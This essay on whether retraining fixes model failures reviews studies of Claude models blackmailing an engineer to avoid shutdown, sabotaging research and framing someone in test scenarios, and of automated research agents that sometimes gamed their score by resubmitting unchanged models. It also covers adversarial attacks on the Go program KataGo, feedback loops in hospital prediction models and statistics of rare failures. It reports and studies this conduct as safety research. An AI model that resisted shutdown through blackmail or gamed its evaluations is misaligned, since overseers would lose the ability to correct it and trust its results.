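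The study covers one model, uses mostly questions from templates, and relies on one person for all the human labels. Its exact figures may not carry over to other models. However, a repair rate can mislead for any model, because a test made up only of past failures leaves out the cases that retraining might break.

### Three explanations for blackmail

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 language models sometimes acted very badly when they worked as agents, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Anthropic could not sensibly correct this failure one case at a time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct it. Anthropic was studying its own models, largely with its own tests, and has an interest in showing that its corrections work.

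They considered three explanations:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for skills.
- The safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools to use. In the agent scenarios, the model therefore fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

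They now think the third is largely responsible. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training were tied to that name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The models also kept improving during reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good outputs. If that stage were causing the problem, they should have got worse.

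This evidence fits the third explanation well, but it doesn't exclude the others. Stories about kind AIs might reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches with different causes. The reinforcement learning in this experiment used only environments that target harmlessness, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether training for skills contributed to the blackmail.

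### Training on the behaviour and training on the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried retraining on scenarios much like the failed tests. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, kept only the responses in which the AI declined to do so, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

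The researchers then changed the responses. While generating them, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules, and they removed these instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI still declined but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just continuing with its task. Training on the best set of these examples cut the rate to about 3%.

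Another dataset looked quite different from the tests. In it, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI has nothing at stake and takes no action itself. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, the AI declines | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
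| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(The study's introduction gives the last figure as zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.) The advice data did as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, using one twenty-eighth as much text.

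This is the study's best evidence for the third outcome. The advice data contained no blackmail scenarios, so the model could not have learned to recognise them from it. Something more general must have changed inside the model, although the study does not identify what.

Using training data that differed from the tests was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from seeing why an action is right than from seeing the action alone. The rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment shows more clearly that their quality mattered than which improvement was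 responsible.

### The danger of training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues warn developers against corrective training that resembles the test too closely. Anthropic used the blackmail scenario as a sample of how Claude behaves when its goals conflict with ethics, and the sample is informative only as long as Claude behaves similarly in other such conflicts. If developers train on near copies of the scenario, the model may improve only there. The measured rate of blackmail then falls while the wider problem remains, and the developers have lost a test that could have detected it.

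They report that this happened to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the choice of training data. A more controlled comparison of versions of Sonnet 4 had a similar result. The version trained on advice scored best overall on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both versions trained on scenarios like the test.

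They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The developer can then train on nearly all the cases that need fixing, so repairing only the observed cases is enough. But it is hard to know that a fault is narrow before seeing how the model behaves elsewhere.

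The tests in this study were not completely independent of the corrections either, because the researchers compared many versions of their datasets on the same three tests. The winning version probably suits those tests somewhat better than it suits others. The researchers acknowledge that Claude might still take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

### Repairs by automated search

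Some of the most favourable results come from programs that look for failures or corrections on a large scale. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes new questions for a language model, alternating between exploring unfamiliar topics and varying questions that have already exposed a weakness. The program can run calculations or search the web to find the correct answers, and human reviewers gave its answers an average correctness score of 93.6%. That score is high, but the remaining wrong answers will be more common among the recorded failures than among all the questions, for the reason given earlier.

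Huang and colleagues then retrained two models on a mixture of failed and correctly answered questions. Both improved on the kind of questions they had tended to fail, with the largest gains coming from 150 to 200 training examples. The gains shrank slightly with more examples, perhaps because many failures were near repeats. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable. Because the same program found both the training and test failures, the result establishes the second outcome but doesn't show whether the third occurred. The stable benchmark scores rule out broad damage, but they could easily fail to reveal a loss as specific as the one on absent objects.

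Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to design training methods for correcting model failures. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and making claims that a source does not support. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

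The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score 20%, while an ordinary average would give it 42.5%. If a method made no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score was zero. This made it hard for an agent to score well by correcting only one kind of test case.

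The winning method for deception is an example of such a correction. The small model would correctly state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but would repeat a false claim if someone pressed it to or gave it a text containing the claim to continue. Training it to correct such claims might teach it to contradict whatever it is given. The agent therefore paired each text containing a false claim with an otherwise identical text containing the true one, and trained the model to correct the first and continue the second. The model could not get both right by reacting to their shared format.

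### How far the automated repairs reached

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same kind of failure with different material. For models that follow hostile instructions hidden in the data they process, for instance, the held-out benchmark tested the failure in a setting where the model uses tools. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

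They then ran a more open-ended test, in which another AI model invented new scenarios and questioned the retrained models over as many as five turns. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is the most convincing of their tests because nobody had used these conversations to choose the methods, and it suggests that the repairs went well beyond the wording of the benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the resulting method did not generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential.

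The researchers did not claim to have repaired every behavior that goes by the same name. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as having separate mechanisms, and they chose held-out benchmarks that shared the mechanism they had trained against. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

All ten repairs lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. One also lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 10 points. All ten had passed a check meant to reject methods that damaged general abilities. The check compared the margins of error before and after training, and with only 200 prompts the margins were so wide that a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

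In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose the examples, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier tests of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

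The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), raises the broader concern that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They expect this mainly where the work is hard for people to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that already have benchmarks, but their results therefore offer little reassurance about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

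### What a convincing repair test contains

A developer who claims to have repaired a model should be able to show how it does on several sets of cases:

- the observed failures, after someone has checked their labels;
- other failures that were not in the training data, alongside the score of a simple program that cannot see the relevant part of the input;
- ordinary cases picked at random and labelled independently, with separate counts of the answers that retraining repaired and broke;
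- the same problems in new wording, in new formats and from new sources;
- tasks that the retraining was not supposed to affect;
- situations that look unlike the failures but should share their cause, if anyone has a theory of what the cause is.

The developer also needs a control, a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training without the failures. Without one, Qi and Wang would probably have concluded that training on the corrected failures damaged the two-picture task. They would probably also have credited the corrected failures with an improvement that randomly chosen examples could provide almost as well.

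The set of ordinary cases has to be large enough to reveal the damage that matters. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so to notice a drop of 3 points instead of 12 with a check like the one the automated researchers faced, a developer would need about 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200. Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after retraining needs fewer prompts. Suppose that, of 200 prompts, the new model fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 4 that the old one failed. The overall drop is 8 points, small enough to pass that check. But if retraining had made no real difference, the 24 changed answers should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 650 tries.

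Developers should choose the tests before seeing the results and keep at least one test out of the search for a correction. Even then, relying on a single number is risky. Qi and Wang had decided in advance to choose between training recipes using the repair rate, which led to one that trained the model to answer with only yes or no. That recipe also did slightly better on the randomly chosen pairs. But on a separate benchmark about whether objects are present, the model answered yes too often, and the share of its yes answers that were correct fell from 92.4% to 81.3%. The researchers overrode their rule and chose a different recipe.

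How much evidence a developer needs depends on what they claim. Testing many variants of a particular jailbreak and checking a good sample of ordinary requests for regressions may be enough to show that a model now resists that jailbreak. A developer who claims that a model will no longer blackmail anyone needs evidence from situations that look nothing like those in its training.

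## When failures change in response to the correction

A repair can pass all of these tests and still not last, because the tests cover only failures that exist when the developer runs them. Someone who wants the system to fail will look for new weaknesses once the old ones are gone. Failures can also change without an opponent, because people act on the system's outputs and their actions alter the records the developer later uses to retrain it.

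### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and KataGo needs far fewer than 4,096 visits to beat the best human players.

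Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

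Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a new attacker that exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's network typically estimated a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched version, it won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, a search that would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

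The attacker was weak enough that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Retraining against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits, but this did not show that the repair was complete. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about 1,155 GPU-days of compute, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

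Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The last column gives the compute used to train the attacker as a share of the compute used to train the defender:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Special positions, to December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
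| Special positions, to December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Special positions, to May 2024 | new ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Special positions, to May 2024 | new ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different kind of network | new ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

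(Wang and colleagues had put the cost of the original attack at 14%.)

KataGo's developers had continued and expanded their own defence, which was to train it on special positions. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack, but Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that beat the May version with a larger ring.

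For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. With moderate search, each new version soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. The final version still lost to new attackers, although the separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The final version was also weaker in ordinary play, where the original KataGo won 66% of games against it with equal search.

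The third defence tested a theory about what caused the weakness. KataGo's main developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, had learned a local method of judging whether stones were safe, and that this method failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost to a retrained cyclic attacker. Playing at 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks. The attacker used a lot of compute relative to the defender, mainly because its total included the compute for the original attack and because the researchers had trained the transformer much less than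 KataGo.

### Why the result in Go matters

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defence. KataGo is much better than people at ordinary play, whereas image and language models often struggle to surpass people. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. Go is also a contest, so resisting attacks should not conflict with playing well. The developers also knew what to defend against. People can teach a novice to resist the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured.

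Extra training taught KataGo to handle the rings it had trained on, but not this general lesson. Changes in a ring's size or contents that barely matter to a human could still defeat it. In terms of the three degrees of repair, retraining fixed the observed failures and closely similar ones but left in place a cause of other failures.

The defences did usually make successful attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. They also suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still learning its weaknesses, since all their attackers trained against a fixed copy.

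If people are trying to make a system fail, a low failure rate against past attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle future ones. The developer needs to know how much effort a new attack would take, and can only estimate this by paying someone to try.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Patients do not search for weaknesses in a hospital's model, but the hospital can still lose a good model by retraining it. Suppose a warning system estimates each patient's risk of death and alerts doctors whenever the estimate is above 15%. In one group of 1,000 patients a year, 20% die under ordinary care. The system flags them, doctors treat them earlier, and only 8% die. The developer then retrains the system on that year's records, in which 8% of such patients died. The new version estimates their risk at 8%, so it gives no warnings, and deaths go back up to 20%:

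| Year | Estimated risk | Warnings | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | yes | 80 |
| 2 | 8% | no | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | yes | 80 |
| 4 | 8% | no | 200 |

The records contain no errors, and every version correctly learns the death rate in its training data. But an average of 140 patients die each year, compared with the 80 who would have died if the hospital had kept the first version. Doctors' existing habits had lowered the death rate in the asthma case, but here the model's warnings lower it, so each retraining changes what the next one will learn.

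Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

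next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use gives back the same model. The hospital has no stable model because of its threshold: a high estimate leads to a low death rate, and a low estimate leads to a high one. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

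### When repeated retraining settles

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The size of a shift is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
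- β is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The hospital's threshold violates the condition because moving an estimate from 14.9% to 15.1% changes the death rate by 12 percentage points.

Now suppose doctors respond gradually, giving more care as the estimate rises, so that

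death rate = 20% − 0.6 × estimated risk

An estimate of 20% still leads to a death rate of 8%. If the model is just this one estimate and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. Yearly death rates are 8%, 15.2%, 10.9%, 13.5% and so on, and settle at 12.5%. The estimate is then also 12.5%, so the model is accurate and retraining leaves it unchanged. But more patients die than in the first year, when doctors saw the risk under ordinary care.

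Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest average loss on the data that results from its own use. In this example, the optimum is an estimate of 22.7%, which leads to a death rate of 6.4%. The estimate is much too high, but its average squared error is 0.086, compared with 0.109 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone survives. The optimum also helps patients here only by coincidence, since outcomes would be just as easy to predict if nearly everyone died.

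The stable model is close to the optimum when the model has little influence on the data. The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their loss lacks the required curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to many more situations, using algorithms whose total loss over time stays close to that of the best fixed model. A hospital with a stable model would still have to check whether deaths had settled at 12.5% or at 8%.

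### A harmful model can look accurate

Retraining can also confirm a bad policy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It treats only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

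A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose half the patients have each type of tumour. With treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. When the centre adopts the policy, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Retraining on the new records would further lower the model's survival estimate for patients with fast-growing tumours, and they would remain untreated.

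A model can look less accurate because its predictions helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop in pressure, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it to remove this apparent error would penalize the predictions that led doctors to act.

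Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the simple setting they analyse, either a rise or a fall in AUC can accompany harm. To tell which change indicates harm, a hospital has to know whether it previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. They also prove that if predicted rates match actual rates both before and after doctors start using the model, the model has not changed outcomes and so was useless for decisions.

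### Evidence from medical records

A simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions suggests that the effect could be large. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model does not flag. Models can also interfere with each other. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for acute kidney injury, and two models introduced together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The size of these effects depends on how often and how successfully the simulated doctors act on a warning.

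A hospital's records may already contain this problem before it adopts machine learning, because many hospitals use simpler warning scores. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of new models can give paradoxical results if they ignore the existing system. If a warning from the old system leads to treatment that saves a patient, the records count that patient as never having been in danger.

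Other studies have found that regular retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. From 2018 to 2023, a model trained once had an average AUC of 0.875, while one retrained every six months reached 0.893. Retraining every three months gave no further gain. The predictions in such a simulation presumably had no effect on who was admitted, so this finding does not contradict the other results. The patients and the hospital had changed for other reasons, and retraining is well suited to changes of that kind.

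### Where causal knowledge is needed

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the difficulty by separating two quantities that a model might learn. Write Y for the outcome, X for what the hospital knows about a patient, and E for an average. The first model estimates

E[Y | X]

which is the average outcome for patients with features X under ordinary care. Its replacement, trained after the hospital has introduced the first model's scores, estimates

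E[Y | X, do(old scores)]

Here "do" means that the hospital calculates the old scores and gives them to doctors. In the warning example, the first quantity is 20% and the second is 8%. When the hospital replaces the old scores with the new model, it removes the condition under which 8% was correct.

A death rate of 8% in the records is equally consistent with a group that was never in much danger and a group in great danger that the warnings saved. More records of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither can inspecting the model, because it has learned the 8% correctly. The hospital needs to know what the warnings do to patients, but not why the treatment works.

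A first step is to record which patients the model flagged and what doctors did in response. Vaid and his colleagues recommend that hospitals track everyone affected by a model's predictions. A developer with these records could estimate the risk with and without treatment. But doctors may leave a flagged patient untreated because she looks well, so untreated patients are not a fair comparison for treated ones. To correct for the difference, the developer would have to know enough about how doctors decide whom to treat.

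Keeping older records also helps. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports that retraining on a hospital's full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the warning example, however, retraining on equal numbers of patients from before and after the warnings would give an estimate of 14%, still below the threshold. Old records, too, become misleading if ordinary care improves. Liley and colleagues point out that a developer who sees a model's errors grow often cannot tell whether the illness has changed or the model has been effective.

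The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Their outcomes show the risk under current ordinary care, so the developer can safely retrain on them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) examines how large the group should be. If the hospital held out 50 of the 1,000 patients, about six more of them would die than with warnings, and the 20% risk estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Holding out 200 would halve the margin but raise the number of extra deaths to about 24.

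Withholding a useful warning is hard to defend, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical or regulatory constraints may prevent it. The argument for withholding it is that without a hold-out set, the inaccuracy affects everyone. In the example, retraining without one leads to an average of 60 additional deaths a year. A hospital could avoid both the withheld warnings and the additional deaths by never retraining, but only while its patients and treatments stayed the same.

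Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the score fixed and adjusting the treatment instead. The hospital would specify what doctors should do at each level of risk, measure patients' condition after treatment, and improve the instructions each year. This aims directly at reducing deaths, but a rule that specifies treatment may itself need approval as a medical device.

Regulators face the same problem when they approve retraining in advance. Liley and colleagues call an early FDA proposal for updating models "potentially seriously flawed" for this reason. The hospital's second model would pass an accuracy test on the latest records, because it predicts that 8% of patients will die, and 8% did. A plan for updating a model that guides treatment therefore needs a test of how patients fare when doctors use the new version.

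## Rare failures and the arithmetic of finding them

Deaths at the hospital were frequent enough that one year of records showed a change. Many serious failures are far rarer, and a developer may test a model for months without seeing one. Simple arithmetic shows how little a clean test record proves about such failures, and how much a developer gains by fixing them one at a time.

### The rule of three

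Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and a developer tests it on n cases drawn independently from those it will meet in use. The chance that it passes any one case is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the luck less likely than 5%. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

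(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Having no failures on the 4,352 pneumonia test patients would have shown only that the model failed on fewer than about one patient in 1,450.

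To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, a developer needs to test about three million cases without seeing one. A million cases are not enough, because a model that fails once in a million cases on average would still pass a test of that size 37% of the time. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million cases in total, with no further failures.

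The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases the system meets in use, and that somebody recognises every failure. Ten thousand video frames of one street on one afternoon are far from independent, so they count for little more than a single case.

### Why retraining restarts the count

A developer who finds a failure in the three-millionth case will probably retrain the model rather than keep it and collect another 1.7 million cases. The earlier record then describes a model that is no longer in use.

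Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they see to become confident that this has not happened is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network may change every parameter, so its developer cannot argue that most of the system does not depend on the change, as a programmer who changes one line of code can.

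The developer can test a new model on old cases if they have reliable answers and stayed out of the training data. For X-rays, this might take a few hours. But the cases that exposed failures have usually gone into the training data, and a developer who tries many versions on the same test will tend to choose one that does well on it by chance. Old recordings are less useful for testing a self-driving car, because a car that steers differently gets into situations that nobody recorded.

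Frequent updates therefore limit what a record can prove. Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a day and its developer replaces the model every 30 days. Each version handles three million cases. Even if a version never fails, its record of use alone won't be long enough to show a failure rate below one in a million until the day the developer retires it.

### Software that must almost never fail

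Engineers faced this problem in aircraft long before they used neural networks in cars. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so such a strict requirement is reasonable.

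They calculate what an observer with no other information should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the system will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again as it already has. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first watch a billion hours. Prior knowledge can shorten this, but it has to be very strong. To believe in a typical life of a million hours after a test of a thousand, the observer essentially has to have believed it before the test.

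Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

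Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

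Debugging real systems brings the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

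These results concern systems that process perhaps ten inputs a second and must run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 16 days. A diagnostic model is closer to this case, since a computer can process a million X-rays quickly. Testing is then limited by the supply of correct answers, because a radiologist who took one minute per image would need about 25 working years to label three million.

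In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that the main limit had become doubt about whether the test equipment and its answers were correct. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what tests can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it. Tests can show the reliability that many uses of opaque models need. For example, a developer who needs fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases can show it with 30,000 cases without a failure.

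### How many miles a car must drive

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating the cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock held that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the public began using the cars.

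The rule of three gives the lower end of their range. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. In 2016, as GlobalSpec reported, Paddock put the most autonomous miles that any developer had logged at about 1.3 million. Fleets have grown a great deal since, and the same rule shows what a larger total can establish:

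| Miles without a death | 95% upper bound on the death rate | Compared with one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | one per 430,000 miles | 230 times as high |
| 10 million | one per 3.3 million miles | 30 times as high |
| 100 million | one per 33 million miles | 3 times as high |
| 300 million | one per 100 million miles | the same |
| 1 billion | one per 330 million miles | 0.3 times as high |

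Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Over 5.4 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 43. A count of 43 can easily vary by 11 through chance, so even this distance would barely be enough to reveal the difference.

The safety engineer Peter Bishop replied to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), proposing a shorter test that counts crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will protect people whoever is driving. He read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles for this test, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. That distance is feasible, but the test assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that avoided minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian could crash less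 often than human drivers and still kill more people.

Retraining remains a problem even with larger fleets. A company's mileage usually covers many versions of its software, and only the latest is on the road. The pooled total is good evidence of how safe those versions have been on average, but using it to judge the current version assumes that the latest update was no worse than the earlier ones.

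### Finding and fixing faults

Developers do not test a fixed model forever, so it matters how reliable a system becomes if they repair each fault when it appears. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a simple limit for conventional software. Suppose a fault causes r failures per hour on average, and programmers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that the fault is still there after t hours is e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

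r × e^(−rt)

Faults with a high r are probably gone, and faults with a low r hardly ever cause a failure. After 1,000 hours, the contributions look like this:

| Fault causes a failure once every | Chance it is still there | Expected contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | one per 2.2 million hours |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | one per 2,700 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | one per 11,000 hours |
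| 100,000 hours | 99% | one per 101,000 hours |

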